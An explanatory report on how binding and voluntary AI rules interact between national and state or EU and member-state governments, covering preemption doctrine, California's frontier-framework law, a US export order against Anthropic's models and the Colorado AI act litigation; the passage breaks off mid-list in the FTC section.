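# AI rules across two tiers of government when only one tier's rules are binding

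## Two tiers of government and the AI systems they share

Many AI systems are subject to more than one government. In a federation such as Australia or the United States, national and state governments make law for the same people and firms. The European Union (EU) is similar, with EU institutions above 27 member states. The federal or EU level is the upper tier, and the state or member-state level is the lower tier. A public hospital in Sydney that uses software to rank patients by urgency is subject to both tiers, as is the company that sold the software.

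The two tiers often write different kinds of rules, as well as rules with different content. A rule is binding if the person or body it addresses faces a legal or official consequence, such as a fine or a court order, for breaking it. A voluntary rule is guidance, a standard, a code or a framework that they may decline to follow without such a consequence. When one tier's rules are binding and the other's are voluntary, anyone who builds or uses an AI system has to decide how much of the voluntary rules to follow, and judge whether either tier will give any credit for work done to follow the other's rules.

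Australia's governments take their definition of an AI system from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. Roughly, the definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Department of Finance's *National framework for the assurance of AI in government* repeats that definition and adds less precise cues that might lead officials to start an assurance process, a structured check of a system's risks and benefits. For example, a vendor may describe its product as using AI, or the public may believe that it does.

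### Who may make AI rules

Australia has nine governments that can make AI rules: the Commonwealth (federal) government, six states and two territories. The Commonwealth legislates on areas including privacy, communications and consumer protection. The states and territories run most public hospitals, schools and police forces, and set policy for their own agencies. The nine leaders meet as National Cabinet, which on 26 August 2026 affirmed a Commonwealth plan to legislate national AI laws and mandatory standards for large data centres. *Nine governments, one rulebook* (Mansour, Webb and colleagues, 2026) describes this as turning a Commonwealth policy into a shared commitment. That commitment is not yet law, and the Commonwealth intends to legislate in early 2027. In November it announced further plans for developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. The proposed duties include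 risk assessments, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, and a new regulator would enforce them (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*).

In the United States, both Congress and state legislatures can pass AI laws. By June 2026 federal legislation had stalled, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), while states were writing rules on chatbots that talk to children, on AI that employers use and on the developers of large models. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to restrict some federal grants. Six months later the White House had not indicated that it had sued any state over its AI law or withheld any money. Senate negotiators have since drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms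 and override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Two weeks after that report, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to act on AI's wider risks before the November elections.

The EU, the upper tier, has already legislated. Its AI Act is a regulation, so it applies in every member state without national parliaments having to pass it. Howell and Ifayemi (2024), in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a study for the non-profit Partnership on AI, class the Act as binding and note that standards and codes of practice will supply much of its detail. Member states provide many of the authorities that enforce EU law, and they can still legislate on matters that the EU has left open. National authorities may also apply the same law differently. The Internet Governance Forum's *AI Governance,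 Interoperability, and Good practices* (2024), a draft discussion paper, records criticism of national data protection authorities for fragmented decisions about which data developers may use to train AI.

### Mismatches in both directions

Either tier may issue binding rules while the other issues only advisory ones.

Like other organisations covered by the federal Privacy Act, an insurer in Sydney will have a new disclosure duty from 10 December 2026. Under the Australian Privacy Principles, which are part of the Act, its privacy policy must say when it has arranged for a computer program to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect a person. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, points out that the privacy regulator reads this broadly, so the duty applies even if a human reviews the program's output. New South Wales,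 the state that Sydney belongs to, has its own AI assurance framework, which helps project teams document and reduce the risks of an AI project. But the state wrote it for government projects. The insurer may use the framework's method but doesn't have to, and of the two rules, only the federal one can get it into legal trouble.

New South Wales, by contrast, made its framework mandatory for its government agencies in 2022, and the later national assurance framework leaves each government to develop its own policies. The direction of a mismatch therefore depends partly on who is asking, and a label such as "Australia's AI rules are voluntary" is nearly useless unless the reader knows whom it refers to.

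In the United States, developers of frontier models face binding rules from the lower tier of government, the states. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require developers of large advanced models to create protocols against catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack, a power outage or a large-scale hack. The closest federal counterpart, the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), partly overlaps with these laws, but Howell and Ifayemi class it as non-binding. A developer can decline to follow the NIST framework without breaking any federal AI law, but can expect legal consequences for ignoring a state statute in force.

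Which tier's rules are binding can change. Howell and Ifayemi's 2024 list included binding requirements under President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Senate draft would again impose binding federal duties in the United States, and would leave state ones much weaker. Australia's planned legislation would likewise add binding rules at the federal level, where the government has so far relied heavily on guidance and on general laws that predate current AI.

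### Four ways a system comes to be shared

A shared AI system is a single model, product, platform or matching service used under the authority of more than one government. This can happen in at least four ways, and how much control each government has varies greatly among them.

The simplest way for governments to share an AI system is through ordinary sale. A developer can offer the same model in California, New York and Illinois without any agreement among the three states. In June 2026, a bill awaiting the Illinois governor's signature borrowed from the California and New York laws and added a requirement for an independent auditor. According to ABC News, the auditor would review whether developers comply with their own policies. A developer selling in all three states could then have one model, one set of safety protocols, and an auditor required only by Illinois.

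Governments can also run a platform together, or at least depend on the same one. Australia's identity-checking services come close to this. Organisations use them to check identity documents issued by the Commonwealth, such as passports, and by the states, such as driver licences. At a ministers' meeting on 4 September, the federal Attorney-General reported on one component, the Credential Protection Register (Department of Finance, 2026). The register blocks attempts to verify a person with compromised documents and has stopped more than 830,000 fraudulent requests since 2022. Such a register need not contain any AI. But if the operators added a model that scored requests for fraud risk, every government relying on the service would also rely on the model, including governments that had never assessed it.

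In a pooled database, each government contributes records and a matching model runs on the combined set. Australia has designed such a system for driver licences. States and territories take the photographs, a federal department hosts a database for copies, and face-matching software compares a new image of a person with the one on file. Once a state hands over its copies, its control over their use depends heavily on the terms of the handover and the law governing the database.

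The last form is a national programme that states administer, such as Australia's public hospitals. The Australia Today's *National Cabinet locks in record $25bn hospital funding deal* puts Commonwealth funding for state-run hospitals at 219.6 billion Australian dollars between 2026–27 and 2030–31. The deal, as reported, does not involve AI. But if one of these hospitals buys a model that warns of sepsis, state employees will use it, partly at federal expense, and the Commonwealth may have no contract with the vendor. It would then have to exert influence through the funding or through a federal law that applies directly to the vendor.

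### What interoperability of rules means

Interoperability began as an engineering word for machines that can exchange data and work together. Policymakers now also apply it to rules, but Tech Policy Press' *Interoperability in AI Governance* found no global consensus on what it means in that context. Howell and Ifayemi say it is not a term of art.

In a report for the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence, a group of volunteers from many countries under the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, Friedman Levy, Pajaro Velasquez and colleagues (2024) define interoperability as the ways in which initiatives to govern AI, from laws to codes and standards, "could work together to become more effective and impactful". A speaker at the Forum's workshop *Interoperability of AI Governance* (2024) cited an earlier version that also names three layers of interoperability: legal, semantic and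 technical. The semantic layer concerns meaning, for instance whether "high risk" covers the same systems in two laws.

This definition describes an aspiration reasonably well, but it is too loose to test anything with. Two laws could meet it even if a company had to pay for every assessment twice. For two tiers of government, it is more useful to define interoperability of rules narrowly, as the degree to which one tier accepts, or can at least use, work done to satisfy the other's rules. Even under this narrower definition, people who call two sets of rules interoperable may mean any of three things.

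They may mean only that the rules do not contradict each other. Howell and Ifayemi place pairs of frameworks on a spectrum from identical requirements to requirements so contradictory that nobody can follow both. They expect most real trouble in the middle, where a company can comply with both frameworks but has to run two sets of evaluations or certifications. Outright contradiction should be rarer still when one framework is voluntary, because those it applies to can drop it. The Internet Governance Forum draft warns that binding standards may conflict with voluntary frameworks elsewhere. That is a real concern where a contract or grant has made the voluntary framework compulsory in practice, and probably a smaller one otherwise.

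A more demanding sense is that both governments accept the same evidence. A developer writes one risk assessment or test report, and each tier accepts all or most of it. The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* compared AI risk-management frameworks and found that they all follow similar, and in places functionally equivalent, processes. This is somewhat encouraging, but it does not oblige a regulator to accept documents prepared under another framework. Howell and Ifayemi compared the documentation that eight frameworks called for on foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products build). They found no significant interoperability problems yet, because the frameworks contained too little detail about the documents' form and content to conflict much. They expected inconsistencies to appear as detail was added, particularly under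 the EU AI Act. They also warned against reaching agreement by settling on the lowest common denominator, since two governments can share evidence that is of little use to either.

In the remaining sense, which is closest to the engineering one, data and systems can lawfully connect. The formats match, and privacy law on both sides permits records to pass from one government's database to another's and be used there. Friedman Levy and colleagues treat this separately from legal interoperability, as a matter of shared privacy standards, common data formats and data governance.

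A system can have any one of these without the other two. Australia is an example of rules that merely avoid contradiction. iTnews' *Data and Digital Ministers agree to national AI framework* reported that Commonwealth, state and territory ministers agreed the national assurance framework at a meeting in Darwin. The nine governments therefore work from common principles, but each writes its own policies for its own legal setting. Agreement on principles does not by itself make Victoria accept an assessment from New South Wales or give a Victorian agency access to a New South Wales database.

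Governments can share evidence about an AI system without exchanging personal records. Singapore's media and technology regulator and NIST carried out a joint exercise to map AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, onto the NIST risk framework. Such a mapping shows a company which items in one framework correspond to work it has already done under the other. The exercise involved two countries rather than two tiers of government, but a federation could use the same method. Governments that accept the same evidence can still impose contradictory rules. For example, a federal and a state government might both accept the same accuracy report for a model that flags suspicious benefit claims, while the federal rule requires the agency to delete the model's logs after 30 days and the state rule requires it to keep them for two years. The agency could not configure the system to comply with both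 rules.

Even if the same two governments had a valid data-sharing agreement and a working link between their databases, each could still insist on its own accuracy report. The systems would connect lawfully, but the dispute over the logs would remain, and the agency would have to pay for two assessments. Australia has a national agreement on data sharing between its governments, which ministers decided in September 2026 to put through its five-year review. Such an agreement can settle whether information may move, but governments must negotiate separately over whether the other government will trust an assessment of the model that uses the information.

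## What makes a rule binding, and on whom

The Sydney insurer can tell its duties from its options by asking whether a breach has a legal or official consequence. This test does not show who faces the consequence, who may impose it or how long the rule is likely to last. A policy that managers enforce against their own staff and a statute that a regulator enforces against a company are both binding, but a person harmed by an AI system may be able to use the statute but not the policy.

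Five questions describe a rule's force better than the label "binding" or "voluntary":

1. What is its legal source?
2. Whom does it address?
3. Who can enforce it, and with what penalty?
4. Can an affected person invoke it, for example by suing?
5. Who can withdraw it?

The table gives the usual answers for five kinds of instrument.

| Instrument | Legal source | Addressee | Enforcer and penalty | Can an affected person invoke it? | Who can withdraw it? |
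|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature's lawmaking power | Anyone within its terms, including firms and agencies | Regulators, attorneys general and courts, through fines and orders | Only if this or another law gives a right to sue or complain | The legislature, though a court may strike it down |
| Internal government directive | The executive's authority over its own agencies | Officials and agencies | Superiors and central agencies, through discipline or refused approvals | Usually not | The leader or office that issued it |
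| Contract term | The parties' agreement, under contract law | The parties | The other party, through damages, withheld payment or termination | Usually not, unless the contract or a statute gives outsiders rights | The parties together, or one of them if the contract allows it |
| Technical standard | None of its own, until a law or contract adopts it | Anyone who chooses to use it | Nobody directly, though a certifier may refuse a certificate | Only indirectly, as evidence | The standards body |
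| Guidance | A public body's general power to advise | Anyone the body hopes to influence | Nobody directly | Only indirectly, as evidence | The body that issued it, at any time |

The answers can also differ within a single document. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a statute in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report on each new model, but they are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. A developer can ignore that encouragement without penalty, so it makes more sense to ask the five questions about each provision than about a whole law.

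### Mandatory policies that the public cannot enforce

Governments often call an internal policy mandatory, and it does bind their officials, because a president, minister or department head can instruct staff and discipline those who disobey. Members of the public are outside this chain of command, so they cannot enforce the policy unless a statute or a court-made rule gives them a right to.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the federal cybersecurity agency 30 days to release Binding Operational Directives, which are compulsory instructions to civilian federal agencies. One aim was to make security tools, including some advanced AI models, available to state and local authorities and to organisations such as rural hospitals. A closing section, standard in executive orders,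 rules out any right enforceable against the government or its officials. If the directives came late, the president could reprimand or dismiss the people responsible, but a hospital waiting for the tools could not sue under the order.

A patient in New South Wales is probably in a similar position if a hospital skips an assessment that the state's mandatory AI framework requires. The patient would need another ground for a claim, such as discrimination, breach of privacy or negligence.

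Courts sometimes hold governments to their own rules. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the US Supreme Court held that an immigration board had to decide a case using its own judgment, because the attorney general's regulations required it to. Those regulations were published and had the force of law, but courts have been much less consistent about enforcing internal manuals and memos. A policy's author can also usually change it without a vote. President Trump, for example, revoked President Biden's executive order on AI with an executive order of his own.

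### California's self-written safety frameworks

A company's safety policy is ordinarily voluntary, so the company can ignore or delete it. But California requires each large frontier developer to write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), these are developers that had revenue above US$500 million in the previous year and have a model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The guide is written for AI lab staff and published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

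The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, the response to safety incidents, and the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The developer describes its own approach to each topic. The legislature did not set a danger threshold or a minimum testing period.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give outside testers four weeks with every new model, then gives them only one so it can meet a launch date. The section requires the developer to comply with its own framework, though it does not itself require four weeks. Under a nearby section that Kodama and Chen quote, each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

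Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a developer that sincerely and mistakenly believed it was following its framework could still be penalized for not following it.

The developer keeps considerable control over what it owes. It may change its framework if it publishes any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. It can therefore drop a particular promise, but it must still have a framework. A member of the public who suffers harm can't collect the penalty. Employees have a more useful role, since California protects them from retaliation if they report their employer to the government with reasonable cause to believe that it broke its published framework.

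The obvious weakness is that vague promises are harder to break, so a developer that commits to "appropriate" external testing takes on much less legal risk than one that commits to four weeks of it. The ten compulsory topics limit this somewhat, and publication lets outsiders compare companies' frameworks, but neither requires developers to make ambitious commitments. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, calls for more detailed frameworks, according to Kodama and Chen, and may leave less room for vagueness.

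California's approach can also give federal guidance legal force. One of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates national and international standards. If a developer commits in its framework to carrying out the steps in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, California can penalise it for skipping them. NIST's document remains voluntary for developers that make no such commitment. This depends on how the developer words its framework, and is separate from California's power to treat following certain federal rules and guidance as compliance.

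### A voluntary federal framework and a binding export order

The White House order of 2 June also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could ask whether a model still in development was a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that designation after classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities. The developer could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit.

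Taken alone, this is an invitation that a developer can decline without penalty. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argued within a week that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Developers that join have limited ability to contest a designation, because the record is classified and the order does not define the standard, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

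Ten days after the order, the government used a different instrument, a letter to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. In it, the government directed the company to cut off access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Because the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026), it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

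The letter came from the Commerce Department, which runs US export controls. It was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad.

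Lawyers disagreed over whether Commerce had the power to do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is sceptical. Someone who asks a model a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code, and Commerce had explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. The letter also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, but it covered foreigners of every nationality. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably covers some of what a model writes. But the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members doubted that existing law already covered it.

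In practice, the letter took effect without a judge first settling its legality. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but obeyed the same evening. An outside company challenged the letter in court on 23 June. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

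Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argued in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this made the voluntary framework compulsory. His main evidence, besides the Anthropic letter, is how Anthropic's competitor OpenAI released GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI limited the new model to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested this. It launched the model broadly only after the administration gave what Axios reported as a green light on 8 July. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still described a "de facto" licensing system and listed basic matters that remained unknown, such as which models the framework covers.

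Conner's employer is a progressive think tank, but writers on the right reached much the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the programme a de facto involuntary approval regime, and the American Enterprise Institute's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* describes an ad hoc licensing regime.

There is good evidence that in June and July the government was deciding when models could be released. The evidence about the framework itself, which officials finalised only around 1 August, is weaker. Commerce may also have been reacting to one specific danger. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser whom Rozenshtein cites, the controls were a last resort after Anthropic refused both to fix a way around Fable's safeguards and to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor flaws,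 which other public models could also find. Even on Sacks's account, a company turned down a government request and then received a binding order that removed its best products from the market, which other developers have reason to keep in mind when the government makes its next request.

The framework's text might settle some of this, but the administration has refused to release it. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government withheld all 30 documents it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a small site's summary of the official index, lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages to AI labs about which partners the government had cleared for early access. The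 earliest message dates from 25 June, so the clearances began before the framework was final. On the framework's legal authority, the government pointed only to a draft executive order, which it also withheld.

Outsiders therefore cannot confidently answer even the first of the five questions. The framework may well carry no penalty of its own, but since June no frontier developer can be sure that declining will have no official consequence. A developer considering whether to decline also has to consider the other powers that the same government could use against it.

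### Guidance as evidence in court

Guidance can have legal effects without any pressure from the body that wrote it. In a negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. The court may consult published guidance when deciding what reasonable care would have involved.

Departing from guidance does not prove negligence, but it can support a claim. Suppose a hospital adopts a triage model without testing it on local patients, and the model gives low priority to someone with sepsis. If national guidance recommended local testing, the patient's lawyers could use it to argue that the precaution was well known and practical. The hospital might answer that the guidance concerned other kinds of system, or that testing would not have caught the error. Breaking a safety statute is more serious, since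 in many US states that alone can establish a lack of care.

Following the usual practice isn't a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tug owner liable because its tugs lacked working radios that would have brought storm warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. In *Jones v Bartlett* (2000), by contrast, Australia's High Court found that landlords had not been negligent over a glass door that met the standard of its day but not a newer one. A court can give weight to a standard without requiring owners to replace what they already have whenever the standard changes.

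Standards for glass specify measurable properties such as thickness. NIST's AI framework mostly describes processes for identifying, measuring and managing risk, so it may be harder to prove that a company didn't follow it. A specific recommendation, such as testing a medical model on local patients before use, would probably carry more weight.

A company that claims to follow guidance takes on a separate risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive practices, which are roughly claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2019 the FTC found that Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data, had deceived consumers partly by claiming to participate in Privacy Shield after its certification had lapsed. Privacy Shield was a voluntary programme for moving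 personal data from the EU to the United States. An AI vendor could face similar action if it advertised compliance with NIST's framework but never assessed its product's risks. A looser claim, such as "informed by" the framework, would be harder to prove false.

Private individuals cannot sue under the FTC's statute, although many state consumer laws allow them to. The Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading conduct in trade and lets people who lose money because of it claim damages without waiting for a regulator. A company can avoid the deception risk by making no public claims about the guidance it follows, but this does not protect it in a negligence case, because a court can consider relevant guidance even if the company never mentioned it.

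## Whether a voluntary national rule can displace a binding state law

In the United States, Australia and the EU, an upper-tier rule can displace a lower-tier law only if the upper-tier rule is also binding law. A court may consult voluntary guidance when it decides whether a hospital or company took reasonable care, but it can't use that guidance to override another government's statute. The three legal orders differ in what they count as a conflict between laws and in how far their courts must consider non-binding guidance.

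### Preemption in the United States

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes the Constitution, treaties and federal laws supreme over state law. When a federal law displaces a state law, American lawyers call it preemption. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* explains that the simplest form is express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation contains words that override state law. Courts infer field preemption without such words when federal law covers a whole area, such as nuclear safety, so fully that it leaves no room for state law.

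Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law would obstruct Congress's goals. For example, a company could not obey contradictory federal and state laws on how long to keep an AI model's logs.

Obstruction is much more open to dispute. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver claimed that Honda should have fitted her car with an airbag, which no federal rule prohibited. But a federal regulation deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices so that they would gradually introduce a mix of them, and the Supreme Court held that her claim would obstruct that plan. The regulation was binding, and Congress had authorised the transport department to make it.

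The Court gave far less weight to an agency's opinion in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm after a clinician injected her with an anti-nausea drug that entered an artery. A Vermont jury found that Wyeth, the drug's manufacturer, had given an inadequate warning. Wyeth argued that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label, and cited a 2006 document in which the FDA declared that federal law preempted lawsuits like Levine's.

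The Court ruled for Levine. Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without first getting the FDA's permission, so it could have obeyed both federal and state law. The FDA's declaration did not change the Court's conclusion. The agency had reversed its long-standing position without giving the states a chance to comment, and the Court said such a view deserves weight only to the extent that it is thorough, consistent and persuasive. An agency can therefore help a court understand how a federal law works, but the court decides whether that law displaces a state one.

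### Inconsistency in Australia

Under section 109 of Australia's Constitution, a Commonwealth law prevails over an inconsistent state law, which is invalid to the extent of the inconsistency. "Invalid" here means inoperative, so the state law remains enacted and takes effect again if the Commonwealth repeals its own law.

The High Court finds a state law inconsistent with a Commonwealth law when a person can't obey both, when the state law would take away a right the Commonwealth law grants, or when the Commonwealth meant its law to be the complete law on a subject. In *Clyde Engineering v Cowburn* (1926), a federal industrial award set a 48-hour working week, while New South Wales law set 44 hours. Employers could have obeyed both by giving their staff the shorter week on full pay. The Court still held the state law inoperative, because the award was meant to settle the matter completely.

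The award could override state law because a Commonwealth statute gave it legal force, and regulations can do so for the same reason. Administrative directions cannot, a point lawyers usually trace to *Airlines of New South Wales v New South Wales* (1964). Neither can a policy or an agreement among ministers. The national framework for the assurance of AI in government therefore cannot invalidate any state act, however many governments have endorsed it.

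The legislation that the Commonwealth plans to introduce in early 2027 could displace binding state AI laws. Its effect would depend heavily on whether Parliament meant it to be the complete law on the subject. Parliament can instead preserve state laws, as the Privacy Act does for those on personal information that can operate alongside it. The Act's disclosure duty, which begins on 10 December, will therefore not displace a state privacy law merely because both apply to the same insurer.

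### Primacy and recommendations in the EU

Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) sets out the legal force of each kind of EU act. A regulation binds everyone it covers, in every member state. A directive binds member states to achieve a result but lets them choose how, and a decision binds those it is addressed to. Recommendations and opinions have no binding force.

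National courts must refuse to apply a national law that conflicts with binding EU law. The EU's Court of Justice established this in *Costa v ENEL* (1964) and *Simmenthal* (1978). An EU recommendation doesn't have this effect, but the Court held in *Grimaldi* (1989) that national courts may not ignore one.

Salvatore Grimaldi had worked in Belgium and wanted compensation for a hand condition that was not on Belgium's list of occupational diseases. He relied on recommendations in which the European Commission urged member states to adopt a common list and to compensate workers who could prove that their work had caused an unlisted disease. The European Court of Justice held that the recommendations gave him no rights he could enforce in a national court. But national judges had to consider them, particularly when the recommendations helped to interpret a national law that implemented them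 or when they supplemented binding EU rules.

Suppose the European Commission recommended that a qualified teacher check each exam mark awarded by AI, and a member state implemented this with a law requiring "adequate human review" of those marks. A judge there would have to consider the recommendation when deciding what "adequate" meant. If the law instead expressly allowed schools to check a sample, the recommendation could not override it. American judges have no equivalent duty to consider agency opinions, though a clear national statute overrides the nonbinding guidance in both cases.

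### What Executive Order 14365 directs

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to replace varied state AI rules with a uniform and "minimally burdensome" federal policy. The order could not itself repeal or suspend a state law, but it gave several federal officials the job of finding something that might:

- The attorney general had to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws inconsistent with the policy. The Justice Department did so on 9 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* (2026).
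- The Commerce Department had to review state AI laws and refer "onerous" ones to the task force. This was due by 11 March, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported.
- The FTC had to explain when its consumer protection statute preempts state laws that require companies to alter an AI model's "truthful outputs".
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
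- White House advisers had to propose legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The order also used broadband funding as leverage over the states.

A lawsuit can stop a state from enforcing its law, but only if a judge agrees. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes a sequence in which Commerce refers a state law, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction ordering the state to stop enforcing it. Until then, a company in the state has the same duties as before. The executive order lets the task force argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful on some other ground. It does not give the task force any new federal rule on which to base a preemption claim.

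Legislation would be much more powerful than the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on 20 March 2026, which only makes recommendations to Congress. If a company stopped following a state AI law because of the framework, the framework would not be a defence in court. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) recounts how Congress failed twice in 2025 to block state AI laws, and at the end of July 2026 no federal statute preempted them.

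### Colorado's two AI acts

The order named only one state AI law, Colorado's. Governor Jared Polis had signed that law, Senate Bill 24-205, on 17 May 2024. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or borrowers, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Such discrimination included disparate impact, where a system applies the same rule to everyone but disadvantages one group much more than others.

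Technology companies objected to the act's cost, and in August 2025 legislators delayed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026 so that they could revise it, according to StateScoop. A working group that Polis had set up proposed a substantial rewrite in March.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over the state's AI act on 9 April (Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) gives the case's early history). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists four claims. xAI argued that the act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by compelling speech and discriminating by viewpoint. It also argued that the act regulated businesses outside Colorado, that key provisions were too vague, and that the act denied people equal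 protection of the law.

About two weeks later the Justice Department intervened with its own complaint. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) calls this the first federal move to invalidate a state AI law under the order. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) explains that the department relied on equal protection. The department alleged that the act both compelled and authorised discrimination by race, sex and religion. The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination had excluded some uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

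All of these claims rest on the Constitution, so a win for xAI or the department against Colorado's law would not establish whether a federal policy can displace a state statute.

On 24 April, xAI, the department and Weiser jointly asked the court to pause the case while legislators reconsidered the act. A magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. The order from the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the deadlines. It also barred Weiser from enforcing the act, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, against violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The state had agreed to this, and the court had not found that the act was probably unconstitutional.

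Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is considerably narrower, covering automated technology that materially influences important decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. Developers must give deployers documentation, and deployers must notify the people affected. When someone sues for discrimination under existing state law, the act divides fault between developers and deployers. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for.

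The new act did not end the lawsuit. Under the April order, xAI has 28 days to request an injunction, and to amend its complaint if necessary, after "final adoption of rulemaking" under the old act or its replacement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) treated the passage of a replacement law as also starting the 28 days, which would have put the deadline in June. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) counted them from the final rules, which fits the order's wording better.

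The attorney general's office scheduled a hearing on its draft rules for 26 October. Earlier that month, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the litigation continued and enforcement remained suspended. If the office adopted final rules on 15 December, for example, xAI would have until 12 January to file. By 12 January, the act would have been in force for nearly two weeks, but the attorney general could not yet enforce it.

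Colorado's act is binding, and companies would be unwise to ignore it even though a standstill keeps the attorney general from enforcing it for now. The standstill does not prevent a rejected tenant from suing a landlord under older discrimination law. It will end 14 days after the court rules on the injunction, whatever the ruling, and if xAI loses, Colorado can enforce the act against later violations.

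A lawsuit does not automatically suspend a state law, as xAI's case in Minnesota shows. On 27 July, xAI sued over the state's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary images of people into realistic nude ones. The ban carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. The court refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). The law took effect on 1 August, and xAI has appealed against the court's September decision. In Colorado, xAI got a pause because the state consented.

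### The FTC's case against state AI laws

The FTC published the statement that the order required on 1 July 2026, as a proposal. It offers the administration's most developed argument that an existing federal statute already displaces some state AI laws. That statute is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The argument has four premises:

1. AI companies have told consumers, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow, and consumers reasonably expect this.
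2. A company that steers its system towards a different objective, without adequately disclosing it, is likely to deceive consumers.
3. State laws such as Colorado's may lead companies to steer their systems in this way.
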